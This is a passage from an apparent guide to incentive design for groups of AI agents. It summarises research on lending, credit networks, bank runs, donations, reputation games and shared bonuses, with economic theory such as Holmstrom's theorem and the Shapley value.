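The borrowers can pay 22 coins with only 20 in existence because 2 of the coins get used twice. The lender spends its 2 coins of interest on fixes and ends up with its original 20 coins. Default is unavoidable only if the lender doesn't spend its interest, or if the whole sum is due at once, because the lender then has no interest to spend before the deadline. Borrowers could also settle the last 2 coins in work.

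When loans run indefinitely, how long the system lasts depends on what the lender does with the interest. Suppose the borrowers borrow 20 coins, never repay the principal, and pay 2 coins of interest every round. If the lender spends all the interest on the borrowers' work, they can keep paying forever. If it spends half, they lose 1 coin per round and can't make the payment in round 20. If it spends nothing, they can't pay in round 11. The lender could also lend the interest back to them, but then the debt would grow by 10% per round, and by round 26 the interest alone would exceed the 20 coins originally lent.

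Spending also has to reach the agents that owe money. If the lender buys all its fixes from two of its ten borrowers, the other eight may default even though there are enough coins in total to repay every loan.

Some language models would probably make poor lenders for this reason. In the simulated Nepali town, agents kept almost all of the money they received as a grant, and a lender that did the same would steadily take money out of circulation. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, which would require a simulation that accounts for every coin, like the one Regmi and colleagues built for their town. They point out that two earlier simulations of whole economies with language-model agents, EconAgent and EconSimulacra, did not conserve money in each transaction. In such a simulation, the accounting could mask a shortage of coins.

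### Credit networks

Agents can also lend to each other without a common currency. In a credit network, each agent issues its own IOUs and accepts other agents' IOUs up to a limit it sets for each agent. *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (2010) studies how well such a network can carry payments when its members trade repeatedly.

Suppose agent A accepts up to 5 coins of B's IOUs, and B accepts up to 3 coins of C's. C wants to buy a fix from A for 2 coins, but A doesn't know C and won't take its IOUs. C can instead give B an IOU for 2 coins, and B can pay A with its own IOU for the same amount. B can then take 1 more coin of C's IOUs, and A can take 3 more of B's. If C later does 2 coins' worth of work for A, A returns B's IOU, B returns C's, and both full limits are available again.

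The payment works whenever a chain of sufficient trust runs from the seller to the buyer. If C disappears after the first purchase, B loses 2 coins but still owes A. No agent can lose more than the credit it chose to extend. Requiring trust also gives some protection against false identities, since a hundred new copies of C get nothing unless somebody decides to trust them.

An agent that accepts 5 coins of IOUs from each of four others could lose 20 coins if all four default, so it may also want to limit its total lending. *Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents* (2019) shows that networks keep most of their useful properties when each agent adds such a limit.

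In a credit network, the developer doesn't have to choose a money supply, but each agent has to judge whom to trust and how much. The repayment condition applies to every link, so B should accept C's IOUs only up to the amount C would repay to keep its place in the network. The developer would also need software to find the chains, since the language-model agents that Krishnan and Imas tested never passed their IOUs on.

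### Runs, refinancing and crowdfunding

A borrower that can afford to repay all its lenders may still fail if they all want their money at once. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, used a set of simulations called FRAIL to test how often this happens. They tested seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Each model played three games under four sets of rules, five times each, and all the agents in an episode ran on the same model.

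In the bank run, 15 depositors each have about 1 unit in a bank. Over 12 rounds, each can withdraw its unit or leave it. If the bank survives, depositors that stayed get 1.114 each. The bank has 1.125 units in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early. With equal deposits, the bank can survive eight withdrawals, but the ninth makes it insolvent and leaves the remaining six depositors with about 0.82 each. A depositor facing those two outcomes should stay only if it thinks the bank has at least a 61% chance of surviving.

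In debt rollover, eight creditors have each lent a borrower 1 unit at 2% interest per round. Two of the loans fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or wait. The borrower has little cash, its assets start paying out only in round 4, and it gets 0.7 per unit if it sells them early. If both creditors whose loans fall due in round 1 demand repayment, selling assets to pay them leaves the borrower just short of what it owes the other six.

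In one crowdfunding setup, 15 investors can each pledge 1 unit to a project that needs 14. If the project launches within nine rounds, each investor who pledged gets 1.15 units. Otherwise, they get their pledges back. Idle money earns 3% per round and pledged money earns nothing, so each investor would rather wait until the others have pledged.

Without any way to communicate or make promises, the agents failed in 77% of bank-run episodes, 83% of debt-rollover episodes and 23% of crowdfunding episodes. Good performance in one game didn't carry over to the others. DeepSeek's bank survived all five bank-run episodes, but its borrower defaulted in all five debt-rollover episodes. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for five of the eight crowdfunding failures.

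Fu and colleagues then added three ways to make commitments. Under paid promises, the bank, borrower or project founder offers agents extra money to commit their funds for a set time, and pays only if it succeeds. Agents can't back out. Under an unpaid agreement, the bank, borrower or founder asks for the same commitment without offering money, and agents can leave after one round's notice. Under a coalition, the depositors, creditors or investors organise themselves. Members can see one another's positions and vote to show outsiders how much they have committed. Members must give notice before leaving and can't rejoin.

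The table gives the number of successes out of 35 episodes. The figures in brackets are the agents' combined payoff on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best).

| Game | No commitments | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 8 (0.22) | 19 (0.51) | 25 (0.62) | 26 (0.74) |
| Debt rollover | 6 (0.17) | 18 (0.51) | 22 (0.63) | 20 (0.56) |
| Crowdfunding | 27 (0.79) | 34 (0.82) | 30 (0.88) | 30 (0.92) |

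All three methods helped on average. Coalitions had the highest payoffs in bank runs and crowdfunding, while the unpaid agreement did best in debt rollover. The gaps between the two unpaid methods are small compared with the differences between models. For example, coalitions saved all five of Claude Sonnet 5's banks but none of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

Paying for commitments was weaker partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debt. At the start, the bank's assets exceeded its debts by only 1.465 units, or less than 0.1 for each of the 15 depositors. Any larger promise would by itself have made the bank insolvent. Banks therefore made few offers and secured an average of 8.9 units of commitments, compared with 10.2 under the unpaid agreement and 11.9 under coalitions. The payment was also worthless if the bank failed, so it did little to reassure an agent that expected a failure.

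Early commitments seem to have mattered most. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of episodes succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. In bank runs with coalitions, agents that hadn't joined one reported about a 20% chance of withdrawing. That chance rose towards 53% when no agents made commitments.

Fu and colleagues conclude that communication works better than compensation, but the experiment doesn't separate the two, because paid promises also differed from both unpaid methods in whether agents could leave and what they could see. All three methods gave agents more recent information than they had in the baseline. Payment had one clear success with Claude Sonnet 5, which launched all five of its crowdfunding projects when the founder paid, but none in the baseline or under either unpaid method. Its combined payoff still fell slightly,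 from 0.63 to 0.59.

The experiment may also have exaggerated the bank failures, because each agent reported a probability of withdrawing and the program then drew its action at random. If all 15 depositors reported only 10% in every round, about 11 would still have withdrawn by round 12, more than the bank can survive. The reported probabilities were often much higher than that, so the random draws can't explain all the failures, but letting agents choose directly would be a fairer test. Changing the financial conditions made less difference. In a rerun with four of the models, higher returns and more cash saved only 3 of 20 banks.

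The type of AI also affects the result. *Ex Machina Financial Stability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors who can withdraw from a mutual fund. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund might default. Language models reasoned better about the structure of the game, but their predictions of what the others would do differed, which made coordination harder.

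A group of five agents could easily create this problem. Suppose each deposits 4 coins in a shared lending pool, which lends out 15 of the 20 coins for five rounds and lets depositors withdraw at any time. If two agents withdrew their deposits, the pool would owe them 8 coins but have only 5 left. The developer can avoid this by locking deposits until the loans are due. If agents need access to their coins sooner, FRAIL suggests asking them to commit before the pool starts lending and showing everyone the total.

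### A lending market with collateral

*Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) tested whether the way a system presents choices affects how much its agents borrow. Each market had 15 borrowers, five running on each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In each of 15 rounds, a borrower could borrow to buy more of a token that served as collateral, sell collateral to repay debt, or do nothing. A borrower could take new loans only up to a total debt of 70% of its collateral's value. If its debt rose above 80% of that value, the system sold collateral to repay half the debt.

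Li ran 12 pairs of markets. In one market of each pair, all the borrowers saw the three options in the same order, while in the other the order varied between borrowers. The market with the shared order ended with more debt than its partner in all four pairs where borrowing was listed first, and with less debt in all four where repayment was listed first. Markets with borrowing first finished with 58% more debt than those with repayment first. If the order had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in 2 of 8,100 possible assignments.

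The collateral rule didn't prevent this because it limited new loans but never required anyone to repay early. The rules allowed 41% of the difference in borrowing that the agents asked for, but 93% of the difference in repayment. The rule also valued collateral at the market price, which rose whenever agents bought tokens. An agent with 10 tokens at a price of 100 can owe up to 700. If purchases push the price to 105, it can owe 735, even if the tokens would fetch only 100 each elsewhere. A developer who accepts collateral should value it at a price that borrowers can't move.

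No borrower defaulted and the system never sold anyone's collateral, so the experiment doesn't show how well liquidation works. When Li applied a fixed fall in price to the final accounts, losses were about four times as large in the markets that listed borrowing first. The models were small, and their behaviour varied widely. Llama bought 86% of the tokens bought on credit, while Qwen never traded. Larger models may be less sensitive to the order of a list, but varying the order between agents takes little effort and prevents it from biasing every agent toward the same choice.

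Li's market charged no interest, and every version of FRAIL charged 2% per round on loans. No published experiment appears to vary the interest rate on loans between AI agents, so only theory predicts how it affects their cooperation. A developer planning to charge interest should first run the group with interest-free loans, then raise the rate in steps and record how often agents help as well as how often they default. An agent may repay every loan on time but do less unpaid work for the group because it is spending its time earning coins to repay its lender.

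## Allowing donations between agents

An agent with no coins and poor prospects may be unable to borrow, because lenders need to expect repayment. It can still receive a donation, which creates no debt, but the donor needs some other reason to give.

Suppose one of the five agents has run out of coins, and another gives it the 3 coins it needs to buy computing to repair the shared tool. If the recipient makes the fix, the donor gets 2 units back as its share of the output and so loses 1, while the group gains 7. The donor would also have lost 1 by making the fix itself. If the recipient wastes the coins, the donor and the group both lose 3.

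### Three reasons to give

The first reason is that the donor values the group's total payoff. Suppose each donated coin produces output worth r coins, none of which goes to the donor. The donor loses 1 coin and the group's total rises by r − 1. An agent that puts weight w on the group's total and 1 − w on its own payoff should give when w × r is more than 1. This means r must be above 1 if the agent cares only about the total, or above 2 if it weighs the two equally.

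An agent may also give because it expects others to see its record and help it later, which biologists and economists call indirect reciprocity. As with people who take turns helping one another, giving can be worthwhile if δ is at least c/b, where c is what a gift costs the donor and b is what it is worth to the recipient. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove this for agents that never meet the same partner twice, as long as everyone can see or hear about who gave. They also prove that payoff-seeking agents won't give if only the two partners know what happened, or if the game has a known last round.

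Reputation supports gifts of coins less easily than it supports help, because a coin is usually worth as much to the donor as to the recipient. The cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) is then 1, which is too high for reputation to sustain the gift. Reputation can sustain it only if the coin is worth more to the recipient, for example because the recipient can't work without one.

Finally, a gift may change what the recipient does. If a gift of g coins raises the chance of some action by p, and the action is worth v to the donor, the donor gains on average when p × v is more than g. A fix to the shared tool is worth 2 units to each agent that didn't make it, so a donor gains from giving 1.5 coins only if the gift raises the chance of a fix by more than 75 percentage points. Once the recipient has the coins, it gains nothing by doing the work. The gift therefore changes its behavior only by letting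 it do something it couldn't otherwise afford, or by teaching it that fixing tools attracts gifts.

### Donations in the Energy Society

Hansen and colleagues tested the first reason with five small language models. They ran every version with the same five random seeds, so that each offered the same jobs, and each run lasted up to 30 rounds. In each round, the agents recommended actions to one another, and then each chose to attempt one of 12 exam questions, donate energy, or do nothing for 10 units. The charge for writing text also applied to their reasoning and recommendations. The prompt told agents to maximise either their own energy (competitive) or the total (cooperative).

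| Model | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Energy earned per unit spent, competitive | Energy earned per unit spent, cooperative | Actions spent donating, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13% |
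| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0% |

Models made donations only under the cooperative prompt. The two larger models received about 12 per run between them, and each stayed active for about five rounds longer. This left the smaller models worse off. Gemma4-E4B ran out of energy in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one, while neither ran out under the competitive prompt. On average, no model earned more than it spent. The spending figures apparently include donations, which would explain part of the drop for the donors. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B donated little, but it attempted more hard questions and usually got them wrong.

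At Qwen3.5-9B's average of 0.36, a gift of 100 units brings back about 36, so the group's total falls by about 64. Donating also uses up the donor's turn. Under the competitive prompt, Gemma4-E4B earned roughly 50 units more per round than it spent, so each turn it used to donate probably cost the group at least another 50.

The 0.36 is an average over everything the model spent, so an extra gift could return more or less. Qwen3.5-9B used about 249 units per round, so a gift of 100 units might not have covered a single attempt. But if the model needed only those 100 units to finish a hard question, they could have earned 800. Measuring the return on an extra gift would require giving energy to randomly chosen agents and comparing their later earnings with those of the other agents.

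Even so, many of the donations probably worked against the agents' instruction to maximise total energy. Hansen and colleagues think the smaller agents were trying to preserve the group's ability to earn. That would have been sensible if the agents they rescued had earned more than they used.

Because only the instruction changed, the experiment can't predict how agents would behave if the developer paid them a share of the group's result.

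When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge on larger models, no agent ran out of energy and donations stopped under the cooperative prompt too. They infer that agents had donated mainly to restart one another rather than to even out balances. But the change also made energy much easier for every agent to earn, since all five models now used 15 units per thousand tokens, half the old rate for the smallest models and a third of it for the largest. The lower charges, rather than the equal rates, could therefore explain the result.

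Removing the discussion before each choice helped the larger models more than donations did. Under the competitive prompt, Qwen3.5-9B lasted 15.6 rounds without discussion and 5.2 with it, because the agents no longer paid to write and read recommendations. Under the cooperative prompt, Gemma4-E4B's donations fell from 29% of its actions to 13% without discussion. However, hard questions also fell from more than a third of the agents' attempts to less than a quarter. Still, a developer whose agents keep running out of currency should look at what the agents are spending it on before relying on donations.

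In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to cancel the reward for a question. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total, all under the competitive prompt. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage took up a turn that the agent could have used to earn energy.

With only five seeds, the exact percentages are unreliable. For example, the number of rounds Gemma4-E4B survived under the cooperative prompt had a standard deviation of 8.8.

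### Giving to build a reputation

Agents in the Energy Society could see one another's recent actions, but the competitive ones didn't use donations to build a reputation. That fits the theory of indirect reciprocity, which requires a donation to be worth more to the recipient than to the donor, because energy was usually worth as much to the donor.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a donation game, starting with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents could give units away, and the recipients got twice what the donors gave up. No two agents met twice. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own units and didn't reveal the number of rounds. After each game, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

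The results varied between models and between runs of the same model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation developed in three of five runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54% of their units in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that if a group's initial donations are below some threshold, its agents will inevitably end up refusing to donate to each other, but five runs are too few to establish this. With GPT-4o, the agents' final resources declined over the generations in every run. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved in several runs before their cooperation collapsed.

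A donor could see what the recipient had last given, what that agent's partner had given before that, and so on for three steps. When Vallinder and Hughes cut this record to one step, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. A longer record may have helped because refusing a free-rider looks like free-riding unless others can see whom the agent refused. In theory, agents that give to everyone can also undermine cooperation. They do as well as donors who refuse free-riders while everybody gives, but if they replace those donors, nobody will refuse free-riders who return.

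Donations can sustain cooperation only if enough partners know the donor's record. In the simplest model, the condition is q × b > c, where q is the probability that a partner knows the record, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the donor. More than 30% of partners need to know the record if a fix costs the donor 3 and is worth 10 to the recipient, and more than half if a gift is worth twice what it costs.

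Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents can spread this information themselves. After each meeting, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff, and the game had no fixed end.

| Model | Donors that gave, no messages | Donors that gave, public messages |
|---|---|---|
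| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Public messages raised giving for every model, although the three lowest figures in the last column varied widely across the five runs. When the agents knew which round was the last, the models Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to give even with messages, while some of the others kept giving. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives rather than less cooperative in general, which could explain the free-riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found. But the most direct comparison in the table, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on and off, shows almost no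 difference.

The messages also gave some protection against abuse. Agents gave less and less to an agent that always refused. With most models, two agents that refused to give, praised each other and falsely criticized the rest still ended up worse off than the honest agents. Replacing the messages with a plain 1 or 0 sharply reduced giving unless the agents knew which number was good. Even then, several models gave less than they had with full messages.

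These models were trained on a great deal of text about gossip and reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes the experiment as a test of whether gossip can coordinate agents that are already capable, and treats whether agents can learn reputation-based giving from payoffs alone as a separate question. A developer using large language models mostly needs an answer to the first question.

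### Gifts between agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more numerical reward. An agent that gives part of its reward to another can therefore directly change what the recipient learns to do. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) distinguishes gifts of reward from gifts of something the recipient needs for its task, such as the energy that restarts an agent.

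In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) put ten learning agents in a field of apples. Apples grew back more slowly when few were left nearby, and not at all once an area was bare. Agents could fire a beam that removed others for 25 steps, or give 1 unit of reward, split among the agents in front of them. In one version, the donor lost what it gave. In the other two, it gave from a separate budget that it couldn't keep. This budget was fixed at 40 units in one version and grew by 1 for every 2 apples collected in the other.

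The agents with budgets went through the same long collapse in the harvest as agents that couldn't give at all. Those that paid for their own gifts avoided most of the collapse and reached their best results nearly 2,000 training episodes sooner. Lupu and Precup attribute much of this advantage to agents learning to avoid giving, rather than to generosity. Training forced agents to take random actions, including gifts they had to pay for. Agents seem to have learned to use the beam to remove whoever stood in front of them so that they wouldn't have to pay. This taught them to aim the beam, which they later used to limit the number of agents picking apples.

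Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. With both beams switched off, agents trained with costly gifts became greedy more slowly than the others. But giving had fallen to nearly zero in every version by the end of training. The agents couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't withhold gifts only from those that never gave back.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, explain why gifts tend to disappear. In a game played once, an agent does better by making the same move without the gift, whatever the others do. Before they disappear, though, gifts can affect which outcome the agents learn.

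The main test was the stag hunt, in which two players each get 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging. A player that hunts alone gets a penalty (6 in the medium-risk version). If its partner forages but gives it 10, the lone hunter ends up with 4, more than it would get by foraging. A few such gifts early in training can make hunting look less dangerous.

| Game | Runs that ended in joint hunting, no gifts | Runs that ended in joint hunting, gifts allowed |
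|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Penalty of 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Penalty of 6, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Each figure comes from 1,024 runs. Gifts helped most when the penalty for hunting alone was large, and slightly hurt when it wasn't, perhaps because the extra actions made the game harder to learn. Even with gifts, most runs ended in foraging. The benefit was much smaller with four players than with two.

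The stag hunt is a coordination problem, since an agent that expects its partner to hunt does best by hunting too. In the project with five agents, each agent does better by not helping, whatever it expects the others to do, so these results don't show that gifts would overcome free-riding. The results also don't apply directly to language models that no longer train. Such a model can respond to a gift only while its prompt or stored notes record it, so it may later forget the gift.

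### Rules for donations

A developer can cap how much an agent gives away. Suppose each agent needs 3 coins per round for computing and must keep enough for three rounds. An agent with 20 coins could then donate up to 11. Limiting the size of each gift isn't enough, because an agent can make a small gift every round until it has nothing left. In the Energy Society, an agent could donate its entire balance.

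Matching makes gifts more attractive. If the developer adds 1 coin to every coin donated, c/b falls from 1 to 0.5, as in the game with doubled gifts, and reputation can support giving when δ is at least 0.5. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) likewise points out that one agent's reward to another adds to total welfare only if the recipient gains more than the giver spends. But matching creates coins whether or not anyone does useful work. If an agent gives its partner 10 coins, the partner receives 20, and if the partner gives them all back, the first agent has 40. The ten-agent scrip system crashed after only 8 extra coins. The developer should therefore limit total matching and refuse to match gifts that go back and forth. There seems to be no published test of matching among language-model agents.

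The developer could also allow gifts only to agents likely to earn them back. A simple rule would block gifts to any agent that has recently earned less than one coin per coin spent. In the Energy Society's main runs, that would have excluded both of the larger models. It would also exclude an agent that spends 3 coins on a fix worth 10 units to the group but earns no coins for it, so the rule has to count output as well as earnings. New agents have no record, so the developer could allow them a few small gifts as a trial.

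A stricter version makes the gift depend on what the recipient does. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) mentions a method called MOCA, which uses contracts to allow gifts only to agents that behave in certain ways. But if the contract releases the coins only after a fix passes its test, the gift becomes a payment, and an agent that needs the coins to start work still can't start.

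The size of a useful gift can also change. Wang and colleagues found that gifts had to grow with the penalty for hunting alone. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) notes that most methods that let agents reward one another are sensitive to reward size. If the price of computing doubles, a fixed gift of 3 coins no longer pays for the fix.

Public records should list gifts and refusals, along with the donor's balance and the recipient's record at the time. Otherwise, an agent that has no coins or refuses a free-rider looks selfish. A single refusal shouldn't count for too much, because it may be an accident. The model in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) includes donors that intend to help but fail by accident, and real agents will also sometimes time out or choose an invalid action.

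### Signs of trouble

Agents that donate too much run down their balances and do less of their own work. Gemma4-E4B attempted a question in every round under the competitive prompt, but in only 68% of its actions under the cooperative one. Replacing bankrupt agents with copies of rich ones makes the damage worse, as it also does when helpers are unpaid.

A permanent dependant keeps needing gifts after it has had a fair chance to recover. Qwen3.5-9B received about one donation for every 1.7 active rounds. The developer can replace such an agent with a cheaper model, give it different work or let it stop. Guaranteed rescue may also encourage other agents to waste coins, just as altruists in a scrip system can leave others with no reason to work.

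The third sign is solicitation, in which agents ask for gifts to themselves. In the Energy Society, agents did this in their recommendations under both prompts. A request can be reasonable in a cooperative group if the agent has a valuable job but lacks the energy to attempt it. Under the competitive prompt, requests were just attempts to get free energy, and in the main runs they never worked.

Allowing donations might work in a group that mixes selfish and generous agents. Hansen and colleagues always gave all five agents the same goal, so no selfish agent asked a generous one for energy. A developer can test this by telling one agent to maximise its own balance and the other four to maximise the group's total, then recording how much the selfish agent asks for, how much it receives and what it does with the coins.

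## Paying a shared bonus

Unlike a donor, who has to choose which agent to support, a developer who pays the whole group when the project does well doesn't need to know who did the work. The drawback is that an agent that did nothing gets the same bonus as one that helped.

### What an equal split costs

In the running example, a fix costs the helper 3 units and adds 10 to the output, of which the helper gets 2. To raise the helper's share to 3, the developer has to give all five agents 3, which takes a pool of 15. The fix supplies only 10 of that, so the developer adds 5 units for every fix, or 25 per round if all five agents help. A share of 3 only lets the helper break even, so the pool has to be slightly larger for the helper to gain from helping.

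A payment to the helper alone would need to add just over 1 unit. The shared bonus costs five times as much because the other four agents collect it too. With twenty agents, the pool has to be 60 to have the same effect. The shared bonus then costs twenty times as much as a direct payment, which is another form of Olson's problem with large groups.

A shared bonus therefore makes sense mainly when the developer can measure the result but can't tell who produced it. This is common when agents edit the same document, or when a hint from one agent saves another an hour of work. A bonus makes less sense for agents that already pursue the group's total. In the Energy Society, a shared objective led agents to donate without any bonus.

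### Holmstrom's theorem

Suppose the developer drops the equal split but still pays out exactly what the group produces. The rule can favour some agents or pay more above a certain output, but payments can depend only on the group's total output because the developer can't see who helped.

When all five agents help, the output is 50, and when one doesn't, it is 40. An agent saves 3 units by not helping, so its payment has to fall by at least 3 when the output falls to 40. The output is 40 whichever agent doesn't help, so the rule has to cut all five payments by at least 3, or 15 altogether. But a rule that always pays out exactly the output can cut only 10, so at least one agent gains by not helping.

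Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that teams face this problem in general. If nobody can observe effort, no rule that always pays out exactly the output makes efficient effort an equilibrium. A group of three would escape the problem in the running example, because three cuts of 3 total less than 10, but in Holmstrom's setting even two agents can't escape it, because they can adjust their effort by small amounts. Efficient agents keep working until one more unit of effort adds only one unit of output. To work that long, each agent needs its own payment to rise by a full unit for every extra unit of output, so two agents' payments would have to rise by 2 when only 1 is available. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, prove the result much as the example does, by adding up what each agent would have to lose for causing the same small shortfall.

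Under the theorem, agents may still do some work when they share output equally. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) summarises the outcome as universal shirking, which is too strong as a general rule. With five agents, each receives a fifth of the output, so an agent does the most valuable work first and stops when another unit of effort no longer adds more than 5 units of output.

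### Ways round the theorem

Holmstrom concluded that a team needs someone who can pay its members more or less than the team produces. Suppose an outside funder keeps the output and pays each agent the output's total value minus 40. When all five agents help, each gets 10 and the funder pays out the full 50. If one doesn't help, every agent gets nothing, so the one that didn't help loses 10 units to save 3. Holmstrom thought this gives firms with an outside owner an advantage over partnerships, whose members divide everything among themselves.

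But the funder now profits from failure. If one agent doesn't help, the funder keeps all 40 units. It could secretly pay that agent 8 units to do nothing, which is more than the 7 the agent would have earned after its costs, and keep the other 32. A developer who wants the project to succeed may not be tempted, but another company acting as the funder might be. The rule can also require agents to pay in. If two agents don't help, each of the five owes 10 units, which an agent with no coins can't pay.

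A target with forfeiture needs no outside money. Each agent gets 10 if the output reaches 50, and otherwise the group throws the output away. Again, an agent that expects the others to help loses 10 by not helping. The rule is hard to enforce after a failure, because there are 40 units to share and everyone would rather have 8 than nothing. An agent that expects the developer to relent can skip the work and collect 8, more than the 7 it gets by helping. The online notes *Holmstrom (1999)* make the same objection, that the team has to commit credibly to destroying output. A developer can write the rule into the software, which is more credible than a promise between people. If the developer instead withholds the agents' coins and keeps the output, the developer becomes a funder who gains from failure.

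Targets are also fragile when agents make mistakes. If all five agents in a group must succeed and each fails by accident 5% of the time, the group hits its target in only 77% of rounds. With 24 agents, that falls to 29%. A bonus of 10 is then worth an average of 2.9 to each agent, less than the 3 that helping costs, so no agent should try. Lowering the target to allow for accidents lets some agents free-ride safely. And if one agent can't reach the target alone, an agent that expects nobody else to help has no reason to start. The crowdfunding projects in FRAIL had a similar threshold.

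Agents often see more of one another's work than the developer does, so the developer could rely on them to report free-riders. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed monitoring as the answer to free-riding in 1972. But monitoring takes work too. Suppose exposing a free-rider takes 1 unit of effort and restores a fix worth 10 units to the group. The monitoring agent's share is 2 units in a group of five, which makes the effort worthwhile, but only 0.5 in a group of twenty.

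Agents can also agree not to report one another. An agent that would lose a bonus of 10 if reported can offer the witness 5 to stay silent. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) analyses agents who work in sequence, know things that the person in charge does not, and can collude. When agents can collude, how they divide the gains affects how well they work, so the person in charge has to plan for it. Informal pressure from colleagues may not help either. Yu and Pant cite research by Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear, who found that such pressure reduces shirking only when team members care about one another.

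Yu and Pant's own model makes agents more loyal instead. A loyal agent values its teammates' success and finds effort less burdensome. Across 3,125 versions of the model, agents with high loyalty typically made about 15 times as much effort as those with low loyalty. The size of that gap follows from the model's assumptions about loyalty, so it doesn't predict how a language model would behave. The model still suggests trying an instruction to give weight to the team's result before paying a bonus, since the instruction costs no coins.

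*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) points out that repeated meetings can also sustain effort, because the agents can withhold future bonuses from each other. All the earlier conditions on δ then apply.

### Measuring more than the total

Holmstrom's result applies to a developer who sees one number. Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* shows that if the output has enough separate dimensions, a rule can usually pay out exactly the output and still make efficient effort an equilibrium. Two dimensions are enough for five agents that each choose one level of effort. For example, the developer might measure both speed and accuracy, and a missing fix to the search tool might affect them differently from a missing fix to the database. Two measures won't always identify the agent responsible, but they can usually rule out at least one of the five. The rule can then fine the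 others and give that agent the money.

A rough ranking of the agents can also work. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that, in a wide range of situations, a simple ranking-based contract can lead team members to share what they know and work efficiently. Suppose the developer ranks the five agents after each round, gives the lowest nothing and divides the output equally among the other four. When everyone helps, each agent has a one-in-five chance of coming last, so it gets 10 units on average and keeps 7 after costs. An agent that doesn't help gets 10 units if it avoids last place, so it does worse than it would by helping if it comes last more than 30% of the time. A random draw would put it last 20% of the time, so the ranking only has to be slightly better than random.

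This rule needs no outside money and no accurate measure of anyone's work. But an agent can now gain by making another agent's work look bad, and it has less reason to help a teammate that might outrank it.

Rewarding agents by rank can also discourage them from saying who deserves help. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* uses the example of the cyclist Mark Cavendish, who complained that his managers made the team work for an unwell leader on a day when Cavendish was strong. A rider has some reason to admit to being unwell if he shares the team's prize, but not if he is paid only for finishing first. An analysis of effort alone leaves out this advantage of group rewards.

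### Marginal contributions and the Shapley value

When the developer can tell what each agent did, a marginal-contribution reward gives each agent the difference between the output with its work and the output without it. If each of the five fixes adds 10 units on its own, each agent earns 10, and the rewards add up to the total output of 50. An agent that doesn't help earns nothing.

If the project instead works only when all five agents help, removing any agent removes the whole output. Each marginal contribution is then 50, so the developer would have to pay 250 in rewards, five times what the project is worth. The agents don't need that much. An equal split gives each agent 10 for work that costs 3, so helping is worthwhile, but only if the others help. An agent that expects each of the other four to help with probability p gets 10 × p⁴ on average, which is more than 3 only if p is above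 74%.

Agents can also duplicate each other's work. If all five write the same fix and only one copy is needed, the output is 10, and removing any one agent would leave it at 10. Each agent's marginal contribution is therefore zero. Paying agents by marginal contribution discourages duplication, but in this case it pays nobody for the fix.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always divides exactly the output. Imagine the agents joining the project one at a time, and record how much the output rises as each one joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average addition over every possible order. If R(C) is the output of a group C, agent i's value is

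φᵢ = sum over all groups C without i of [ |C|! × (N − |C| − 1)! / N! ] × [ R(C with i) − R(C) ]

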